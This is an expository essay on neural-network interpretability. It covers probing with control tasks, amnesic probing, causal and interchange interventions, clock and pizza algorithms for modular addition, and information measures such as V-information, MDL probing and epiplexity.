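A probe that gets high accuracy may have learned much of the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to check for this, using the language model ELMo. The real task was to choose among 45 part-of-speech tags. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so a probe has to memorise each word's tag. The difference between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks is its *selectivity*.

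A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, so its score on the real tags may depend heavily on memorising words. Selectivity, the gap between the two scores, can also change how we compare layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, and that the probe uses this.

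Pimentel and colleagues objected that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so it's odd to prefer probes that are bad at it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that success on the control task comes from the probe alone. Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, trains probes to predict whether patching in a given hidden state will succeed. Whether patching succeeds depends partly on the state's position in the text, so the control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than their controls.

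However, a very selective probe can find information that the network doesn't use. In the two-unit network, a probe that copies the second unit is very selective because it has nothing to memorise. It predicts the output correctly 90% of the time, even though the second unit has no effect on the output.

### Properties the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on a task for which a property was useless, then probed for it. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the examples. A probe then had to identify the tense of new sentences. Guessing would score 50%, but for one type of network the probe scored 82.8%. It scored 82.9% when the network was trained on the same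 amount of data with mixed tenses.

Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, but varying the tense of the training sentences still made almost no difference to it.

The control was not perfect, because the automatic method for identifying tense agreed with the probing dataset's labels only 89% of the time and may have missed some present-tense sentences. An artificial task avoided this problem. Its inputs were pairs of strings made up of the letters *a* and *b*, and the right answer depended only on whether both strings began with the same letter. Half of the strings also contained a *c* at a random later position. A probe detected the *c* with accuracy well above chance, although it did worse when the network had fewer units.

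So networks can encode information that their task doesn't require, but they may still use it. For example, a network trained only on past-tense sentences might still respond to tense when it receives a sentence in the present.

### Removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether BERT uses a property by removing information about it from the model's final representations. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered representations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

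Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. (This is high because the words were visible in the input.)

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without random directions | Word prediction without the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
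| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not harm word prediction. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because the method removed 738 of the representation's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was almost as harmful.

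Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal, but they tested only six properties, too few to rule one out. The result for phrases also depends on the setting. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing information about where phrases start reduced accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than the random control did. This information mattered most in the middle layers there, so BERT may use it early on and only carry it afterwards.

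The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers sometimes recovered a property that Elazar and colleagues had removed from an earlier layer. Removing fewer directions would make the test even weaker. Removing information about phrase starts took 36 directions, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction can't establish whether a network needs the information.

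### Decoding brain scans

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they decode what a person is seeing from a brain scan. In *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) used scans of 15 people who had looked at pictures of 92 objects. They trained linear classifiers to distinguish animate from inanimate objects using small clusters of *voxels*, the tiny blocks that make up a scan. They could decode the distinction at 11,745 voxels, spread throughout the visual areas they scanned.

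They then looked for a link to behaviour. If the brain separates the two categories with a boundary like the classifier's, people should be quicker to categorise objects far from the boundary. They timed another group of people categorising the same pictures. For animate objects, distance from the boundary predicted reaction time at only 6,410 voxels. In a second experiment with different pictures, the numbers were 8,824 and 2,015. The distinction between faces and bodies was decodable at 10,661 voxels, but distance predicted reaction times to faces at just 226, and to bodies at none.

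Grootswagers and colleagues stress that their method is correlational, so even a strong link can't establish that the brain uses the information. The lack of a link doesn't prove that the information is unused either. Reaction times are noisy, and some real links were probably too weak to detect. A region may also serve a task other than the one tested. *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior* found that largely distinct representations in visual cortex were related to reaction times in different categorisation tasks.

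### Tests on current language models

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite the studies of tense, word prediction and brain scans together, and argue that researchers should always test separately whether information is present and whether later computation uses it. Recent experiments on much larger models support this.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion weights. They instructed the model to give wrong answers about whether statements were true or false. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a combination of "features", few of which are active at once. They ranked its 16,384 features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was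 to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small minority.

When Tiwari and colleagues removed features that ranked high on both lists, between 13% and 27% of the model's answers changed, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The shared features' larger effect is expected, since they were chosen partly for their influence on the answer. The small effect of features important to an accurate probe is more informative. It arises partly because a feature can align with the probe but rarely be active. When the team also considered activity in selecting features from the probe, removing those features changed 17.6% of answers.

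Models differ in how much they use the information they carry. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that linear methods could recover the broader category a concept belongs to from all four models tested. Changing this information had a moderate effect on word predictions in most of the models but often had little effect in Qwen3 14B.

Showing that a model never uses some information is harder. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines models that reason in writing before they answer, and tests whether a decodable signal for the final answer controls that answer. The first intervention failed its quality check, so the researchers drew no conclusion from it. In an exploratory test, they replaced the model's entire state at one point with another. This often changed which answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed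 in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The researchers had not decided beforehand how small an effect would count as none, so they did not conclude that the final answer was insensitive to the state.

Premise 2 is therefore true, and real networks carry plenty of information that has little or no effect on the behaviour under study. But the evidence usually covers only one behaviour and one kind of intervention, so it doesn't show that the network never uses the information.

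### Decodability as a limit on use

Defenders of probing can reply that information has to be present before a network can use it. The data processing inequality implies that later layers can't have more information about a property than a layer that all their input passes through. Elazar and colleagues accept this and say that a model cannot use a property if a probe for it does no better than chance. Ravichander and colleagues likewise think that a negative probing result can be more meaningful than a positive one.

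This is right in principle, but the limit applies to the whole layer and every possible decoder. In the earlier exclusive-or example, neither unit of layer A alone carries information about whether the input bits differ, so no probe on a single unit could do better than chance. Yet if the network outputs the exclusive-or, flipping either unit always changes the answer.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found something similar in a network that counts objects in simple images. The network divides each image into patches and computes its answer from a separate summary token. In the middle layers, a linear probe on a single object's patch recovered the total count poorly. But when Huang and Chang replaced that patch's activity with activity from an image with a different count, the answer often changed to match that count. In the final layers, probes on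 the patches were over 90% accurate, but replacing a patch's activity no longer affected the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that by this stage the summary token had stopped taking information from the patches.

When a probe fails to find a piece of information in a network's activations, later layers could still be using that information, unless the probe had access to everything those layers receive and could extract anything they could. Most probes are deliberately simple, so they may miss information that later layers can extract.

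### Decodability as a guide to intervention

The other reply is that researchers can use probes to decide where to intervene. Testing every part of a large model takes a lot of computation, and a probe can narrow the search. How well this works varies widely. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compares probe accuracy at each layer of speech-recognition models with the benefit of steering at that layer. For sex and gender in Whisper, the correlation was almost zero, and the probe did best at layer 9 while steering worked best at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the probe did best at layer 13 while steering worked best at layer 12.

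*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) tested models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and sound. The best layer for probing could be at almost any depth, while steering worked best roughly between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the model. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe with access to the full state of the model Chameleon-7B reached its maximum accuracy at every layer, so its accuracy did not indicate where to intervene. A probe restricted to the direction the researchers used for steering was more helpful. It was perfectly accurate at layer 5, where steering had the largest effect, but it also did well throughout the first 16 layers.

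Researchers can improve on this by also measuring causal effects. *COMPASS* (2026) warns that attention heads selected by decodability alone can have no effect or the opposite of the intended one. It instead selects heads by their effect on the next token, and steering those heads made models more accurate on mathematics problems. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) keeps the probe but restricts it to directions in which a change has a large effect on later layers. The median improvement in steering ranged from 17% to 118% across models, while median accuracy at detecting concepts fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. The ordinary probes had relied partly on directions with little influence on the model, which made them worse for steering but slightly better as detectors, because a detector can use information that the network doesn't.

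## What a causal or mechanistic account adds, and where it falls short

Premise 3, that explaining a behaviour means saying what would change it, comes from a general view of causal explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt this view in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They hold that explaining something means finding what makes a difference to it, and so answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. (Atticus Geiger is not the Geiger who reviewed the information-plane studies.) A network that researchers have reverse-engineered almost completely illustrates what such an explanation adds to a measure of information.

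### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113 (so 100 + 20 gives 7). The network had one layer of attention heads followed by a layer of 512 units, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest until, after about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

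Information measures don't help much here. The network's answers on the training pairs carried as much information about the sum when it had only memorised those pairs as they did after it learned to add. Its answers on new pairs gained information about the sum, but that is just another way of saying they became correct.

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network works like a clock with 113 hours:

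1. It places each number on a circle. The number a becomes the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It finds the position of the sum, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). Going past a full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is correct.

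A single circle would barely separate the correct answer from the closest wrong one. With k = 14, the first scores 1 and the second scores 0.998. The network uses five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If the five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

Much of the evidence comes from the weights. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were noticeably present in the weights that encode the numbers, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. The weights that turn the 512 units into output scores depended almost entirely on ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The predicted function of a + b explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in activity along each direction.

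Nanda and colleagues then tested the account by removing parts of the calculation. For comparison, guessing at random among the 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions from the hidden layer | 5.27 |

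Everything outside the proposed algorithm was slightly harmful, and without the ten directions the network did worse than chance.

Knowing the algorithm also let them check when it had developed. They measured the loss at earlier stages of training, first with only the five frequencies and then with those frequencies removed. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network relied increasingly on the circles, even for pairs it had already memorised, while its loss on new pairs hardly changed. The sudden improvement on new pairs came later, as *weight decay*, which pushes weights towards smaller values during training, removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never learned to generalise.

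This account therefore helps answer all three questions from the first section: how the network gets from input to output, what happens if someone changes a part, and, to some extent, why training produced these weights. But Nanda and colleagues couldn't predict when the improvement would come, and their measures of progress use frequencies they had found in the finished network.

### Clocks and pizzas

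Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that networks can learn two algorithms for this task. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, which can multiply signals from the two numbers. In others, attention gave both numbers a fixed, equal weight, so it could only add their signals. Both kinds reached 100% accuracy. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the first kind used the "clock" algorithm described above and the second used one they called the "pizza".

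The pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions and then doubles its angle. On an ordinary clock face, measuring clockwise from the top, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Their midpoint is at 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock, the right answer. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different.

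The two algorithms give an answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. A pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that numbers on nearly opposite sides of one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely for certain differences between a and b. The pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

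Both networks get every pair right, so their answers are identical and carry the same information about the inputs, 5.88 bits if all pairs are equally likely. The scores behind the answers differ, because in the pizza network the score for the correct answer depends on a − b. A researcher could detect this by measuring the mutual information between that score and a − b, but would have little reason to try without some idea of the mechanism.

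However, the two kinds of network may be more alike than this suggests. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the hidden units by frequency and looked at the total input each unit receives before the nonlinear step. In both the supposed clock network and the pizza network, these totals formed the flat disc of midpoints that the pizza algorithm predicts. They also trained hundreds of new networks and found the two kinds almost indistinguishable by their measures. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

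If they are right, the middle step of Nanda and colleagues' account may need revising too, though the evidence for the circles and the output scores would stand. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues checked the middle step of the pizza account, the doubling, only by running the hidden layer on every possible input, which showed what the layer computes but not how.

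### Testing an algorithm by swapping states

Geiger and colleagues use *causal abstraction* to define precisely what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. They match each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network's internal state. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every intervention on the algorithm has the same effect as the matching intervention on the network.

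The usual test is an *interchange intervention*, which swaps part of the network's state between two inputs. Suppose a network sees two pairs of symbols and has to say whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both match or both differ. The proposed algorithm first decides whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, and then compares the two results. The test goes as follows:

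1. Choose a base input, such as AA BC, and a source input, such as AB CC. The correct answer to each is "no".
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but replace its result for the first pair with the result from the source. Both pairs now count as different, so the algorithm's answer becomes "yes".
3. Run the network on the source, and record the activity that is supposed to stand for the first pair's result.
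4. Run the network on the base, putting the recorded activity in place of its own.
5. Check whether the network answers "yes".

Neither input alone produces a "yes", so the network can't pass by repeating its answer to the source input. Researchers repeat the test with many inputs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, which is how often the network and the algorithm agree. A probe can succeed even if the network ignores the activity the probe reads, but this test requires the network's own output to match the algorithm's.

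Geiger and colleagues give a simple network with hand-chosen weights that contains this algorithm. Two of its units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), which are equal only when the first two inputs match. However, Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work found no set of units in a trained network that played the right role, but that the algorithm appeared after a rotation of the layer's activity. Under Linsker's principle, all such rotations are equally good, but in this test the researcher searches for one in which the swaps have the predicted effects.

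### Causal relevance and causal role

An intervention can show that a part of a network matters without showing what it does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) gave a sound classifier a recording of rain, but replaced the output of one early module with its output for a vacuum cleaner. This raised the score for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the network's classification. The same swap in either of the next two modules also changed the classification. These modules therefore influence the result, but they could be detecting a steady hum, measuring loudness, or passing on a general description of the sound.

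Hu and colleagues call this the difference between *causal relevance* and *causal role*, and they warn that the rest of the network may also react to the intervention. They cite Rushing and Nanda's 2024 study of *self-repair*, in which later parts of a language model partly compensate for removed attention heads. Suppose one head adds 3 points to the score of the correct word, and removing it causes a later head to add 2 extra points. The score then falls by only 1 point, so the experiment underestimates the first head's usual contribution. The amount of compensation also varies across inputs, so there is no fixed correction.

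Brains also compensate for disruption. Hu and colleagues describe how temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, whereas the song recovers after permanent damage. In mice planning a movement, activity in the motor cortex quickly recovered after researchers briefly silenced one hemisphere. When they silenced both, it didn't recover before the mouse had to move. Together, the two mouse experiments suggest that each hemisphere can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which neither experiment could have shown alone.

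Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a part performs, then working out which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should not. Nanda and colleagues' account allows predictions like these. Premise 3 therefore seems right about explanations of how a network produces a behaviour, but it sets only a minimum requirement.

### When any network matches any algorithm

A more basic problem with causal abstraction is that an algorithm can pass every test even when the network does something simpler. Suppose the network copies two input bits, x₁ and x₂, into layer A and then outputs x₂. A more roundabout algorithm computes d, which is 1 if the two bits differ, and then outputs x₁ XOR d, which always equals x₂. Layer A has no unit for d, but we can reversibly re-code its activity (x₁, x₂) as (x₁, d). If we swap d between two inputs and convert the result back to the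 original units, the network's output always matches the algorithm's output under the same swap, so the algorithm passes every test.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a very general version of this. If researchers may use any reversible re-coding of each layer, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, in the sense that it passes every interchange test. The theorem assumes that:

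- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- every layer gives different inputs different states;
- every layer has some state that would produce each possible output;
- the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network gives the right answers.

The argument depends heavily on the second assumption, that each input has its own state. A complicated enough re-coding can then identify the input from the state, compute whatever the algorithm would compute, and store each result in a separate place. The same assumption makes the mutual information between a whole layer and the input uninformative. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the assumption almost always holds for language models.

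Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such matches in practice, using neural networks as the re-codings. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear. The team tried to match it to language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million weights, and reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models with random weights. The algorithm could also be matched to the two smallest models after training, even though they still couldn't do the task.

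The results were more informative when the re-coding was limited to rotations and reflections. The algorithm then approached a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and the match improved roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a re-coding should be. They point out that researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it.

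Mutual information and causal abstraction therefore have the same weakness. Reversible re-coding never changes mutual information, and causal abstraction can match a network to almost anything if every reversible re-coding is allowed. Both become informative only when researchers limit how states may be decoded, and the limits they choose affect what they find. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a transformer that learned to multiply modulo 113. When researchers analysed such networks with waves suited to addition, the networks seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a messy algorithm. With waves suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies stand out, and they show that the network multiplies by adding logarithms. In arithmetic modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5.

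Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still count these matches as implementations, because in principle they let a researcher perfectly control the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. We usually want to know what a system will do with inputs we haven't tested. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces using the algorithm above, we can predict that the child will also succeed with arrows. We would have no reason to expect this from a contrived re-coding. They also cite a 2025 study in which variables located with linear re-codings helped predict how language models would handle new versions of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

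This is a good reply, and it provides a test, which is to fix the re-coding on some inputs and then check it on clearly different ones. But passing the swap test is then not enough for an explanation, because the re-coding must also carry over to new inputs. Defenders of information measures can respond similarly by limiting the decoder, as the next section explains.

### Several accounts of one network

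Even with sensible limits, more than one account may fit. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026), Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that several algorithms can fit one *circuit* (the set of connected parts responsible for some behaviour) and several circuits can fit one algorithm. Finding an account that fits therefore doesn't rule out the others, a problem called *non-identifiability*.

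Williams and colleagues, who hold that no single level of description is the mechanistic one, also question whether a network must have a single correct division into parts. For example, a sparse autoencoder may split a model's activity into more or fewer features depending on the researcher's settings. They think we should judge each division by how well it helps us understand, predict and intervene for the purpose at hand. This standard works when the accounts are compatible, like descriptions of an organ's cells and of their molecules. It doesn't settle disagreements like the one over the clock and pizza networks, where the two sides expect different activity in the same units.

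Sun and Toneva avoid the problem by asking whether two networks use the same algorithm, without trying to identify it. They create many variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then test whether a network's variants are more similar to it than to the other network. They checked the method on 600 transformers built to use six known algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted its contents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method also depends on a limit on decoding, because it counts two representations as similar only if a linear transformation can turn one into the other.

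### Accounts of large models

The modular addition network does one simple task, and Nanda and colleagues said that even this analysis took a lot of manual work. For larger models, researchers mostly have accounts of particular behaviours. One of the best studied is completing a sentence with the right name. According to earlier work that Sun and Toneva cite, the small and medium versions of GPT-2 share one circuit for this, while Pythia models of many sizes share another. Sun and Toneva's results were consistent with this, with an average similarity of 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If sharing within a family holds more widely, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one.

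Explaining everything a language model does is much harder. Sun and Toneva note that nobody knows how to write down a complete algorithm for predicting the next word, and that a search for the responsible circuit may return the entire model. They had some success with narrower parts of the problem. How GPT-2 predicts closing brackets and end-of-sentence punctuation resembled how it identifies parts of speech more closely than how it predicts words in general did.

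Surveys of the field describe similar limits. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, write that most research addresses only fragments of the goal, such as locating a feature or finding one circuit. Cirillo and colleagues (2026) rate the scalability of mechanistic methods as "medium-low" because researchers have to test so many components. Another general limitation they list is poor performance on data unlike the data used in the analysis. This seriously weakens Geiger and colleagues' defence of causal abstraction, which relies on good accounts carrying over to new inputs.

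## Information measures that take account of decoders and causes

Mutual information assumes a decoder that can undo any reversible re-coding, so researchers have tried limiting the decoder. It also can't distinguish a unit that drives the output from one that merely varies with it, a problem they have tried to fix by computing information while intervening on the network.

### Usable information

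Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the ideal decoder with a chosen set of decoders, V. Each decoder f in the set turns a value x into probabilities f(y|x) for the possible values of Y. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest log loss any of them can reach:

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(y|x)].

H_V(Y) is the lowest loss for decoders in V that ignore x, and the *V-information* is the difference:

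I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible decoder, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. Xu and colleagues require that a decoder can always ignore its input, so V-information is never negative.

In the exclusive-or example, let V be the linear readouts that put a weighted sum through a logistic curve to get a probability. Given the two input bits, the best such readout assigns a probability of one half to every input. Its loss is 1 bit, the same as if it ignored the input, so the V-information about whether the bits differ is 0. Layer B's second unit indicates whether they differ, and a readout with a large weight on that unit can bring the loss as close to zero as we like, so the V-information after the layer is 1 bit. The V-information about the second input bit falls from 1 bit before the layer to 0 after it. The Shannon information about each of these two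 quantities is 1 bit both before and after the layer.

The data processing inequality doesn't hold for V-information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted message in a code that someone with unlimited computing power could break. The encrypted text has as much Shannon information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, but a reader can use almost none of it until somebody decrypts the text. V-information is also asymmetric, since some functions are easy to compute but very hard to reverse.

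Limiting the decoders also makes estimation easier. McAllester and Stratos proved that no method can certify a large amount of Shannon information from a modest sample. Xu and colleagues proved that the error in estimating V-information is likely to shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples, if V is simple enough and its probabilities are never too extreme.

Like mutual information, V-information is an average over inputs, but *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a *pointwise* version for single examples. If seeing an input raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.8, that input provides 0.68 bits. If it lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.25, it provides −1 bit.

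Researchers can also measure what one representation adds to another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) explains a method from 2021 that trains one probe on a model's plain word vectors and another on those vectors plus a deeper layer. The second probe's improvement over the first is the usable information that the deeper layer adds. Comparing separate probes for each layer had made deeper layers look worse than they were, because their scores fell when they lost information about the word's identity, even if they had gained information about its context.

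### The cost of learning to decode

V-information takes the best decoder in the set and ignores how hard it is to find. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov accounted for that difficulty. They imagined that Alice and Bob both have a model's representations of some text, but only Alice has the part-of-speech tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A probe that predicts the tags well makes the message shorter, but Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice also has to use bits to convey it.

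She can do this in two ways. In the *variational code*, she sends the probe's weights, using fewer bits for weights that don't need to be precise. In the *online code*, she sends a small batch of tags, they both train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to compress the next, larger batch. If the relation between representations and tags is regular, the probe learns it from the first few batches, and the rest of the tags take very few bits.

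Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which every word has a random tag. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Sending the tags with no model would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
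| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

(The code lengths are for the variational code. The online code gave slightly longer ones, in the same order.)

On layer 0, the probe needed a much longer description for the random tags than for the real ones, because it had to memorise the words. Accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encodes the random tags better, since the probe was more accurate on them. On layer 1, the two accuracies are less than 6 points apart, but the description for the random tags is more than five times as long. The description lengths also changed little across ten different probe settings, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to tune their probes to get a clear difference. This comes close to defining the "ease of extraction" that Pimentel and colleagues left undefined in 2020.

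### Observers with limited computation

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, applied a similar idea to data instead of representations. They consider all programs that assign probabilities to the data X and run within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The length of the best program is the data's *epiplexity*, the structure that an observer with this much computing time can learn. The other term is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random to that observer.

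Suppose a secure random-number generator stretches a secret 128-bit seed into a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 128 bits. For an observer without the seed and with a realistic amount of computing time, the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits, and the epiplexity is close to zero because the observer can find no structure to learn.

Finzi and colleagues estimated both quantities for *cellular automata*, rows of on-or-off cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given the starting row. The starting row determines the final row exactly, so the Shannon entropy of the final row given the starting row is zero for every rule. The models learned rule 15 almost at once, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving slowly on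 rule 54, the only one of the three with high epiplexity. In another experiment, chess games had more epiplexity when the final position came before the moves than when it came after them, though the total Shannon entropy is the same in either order.

The simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss. This estimate is closely related to the online code, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that it is a heuristic. A more rigorous estimate is usually several times smaller, though the two tend to rank datasets similarly. They also warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will help with any particular task.

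Later results fit that warning. In *PRECOCIAL* (2026), researchers trained small networks on data from artificial programs before training them on ordinary text. Programs with higher epiplexity led to better predictions of Wikipedia text (a rank correlation of −0.64 with the prediction error), while the final loss on the programs' own data was almost unrelated to that error. But epiplexity was poor at choosing between similar programs. In two of three searches for a good program, the final program worked better than an earlier candidate with higher epiplexity. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses epiplexity to select or generate data during training.

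Epiplexity is mostly relevant to one of the three questions in the first section, where a network's weights come from, because it estimates how much structure training transfers from the data into the weights. The best program would be something like a mechanism, but epiplexity measures only the program's length.

### Which decoder to choose

All these numbers depend on the decoders a researcher allows. In the earlier example with two input bits, a linear readout with a logistic curve gets 0 bits of information about whether the inputs differ. A linear readout with a hard threshold gets 0.31 bits if it can give a calibrated probability on each side of the threshold. A decoder with a hidden layer gets the full bit.

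One reply is that the network's own architecture determines which probe to use. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose that a probe should have exactly the same form as the part of the network that reads the representation. The probe then measures how much information that part *could* extract with suitable weights. This also clarifies a condition in *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical account in which a state must carry information that the model itself can exploit. A probe is better evidence that the model can exploit the information if it resembles a component of the model.

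Pimentel and colleagues tested the proposal on attention heads, the only parts of a transformer that combine information from several words. They trained a probe with the form of a single head to recover the grammatical tree of a sentence. They estimated that English sentences carry about 31.2 bits of information about their trees, and the probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT. It couldn't extract this much from an untrained model of the same design. But when they used the weights of BERT's own heads instead, no head produced anything much like a grammatical tree. The heads may recover the tree jointly, or BERT may not use most of this information, and Pimentel and colleagues leave the question open.

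So the next layer is a principled choice of decoder, and choosing it rules out probes much stronger than anything in the network. But this choice doesn't settle how much of the network to count as the next part. If V includes everything after an early layer, the decoder may be powerful enough to extract nearly all the Shannon information, which brings back the original problem. Premise 2 also still applies, because a component may not extract the information it could.

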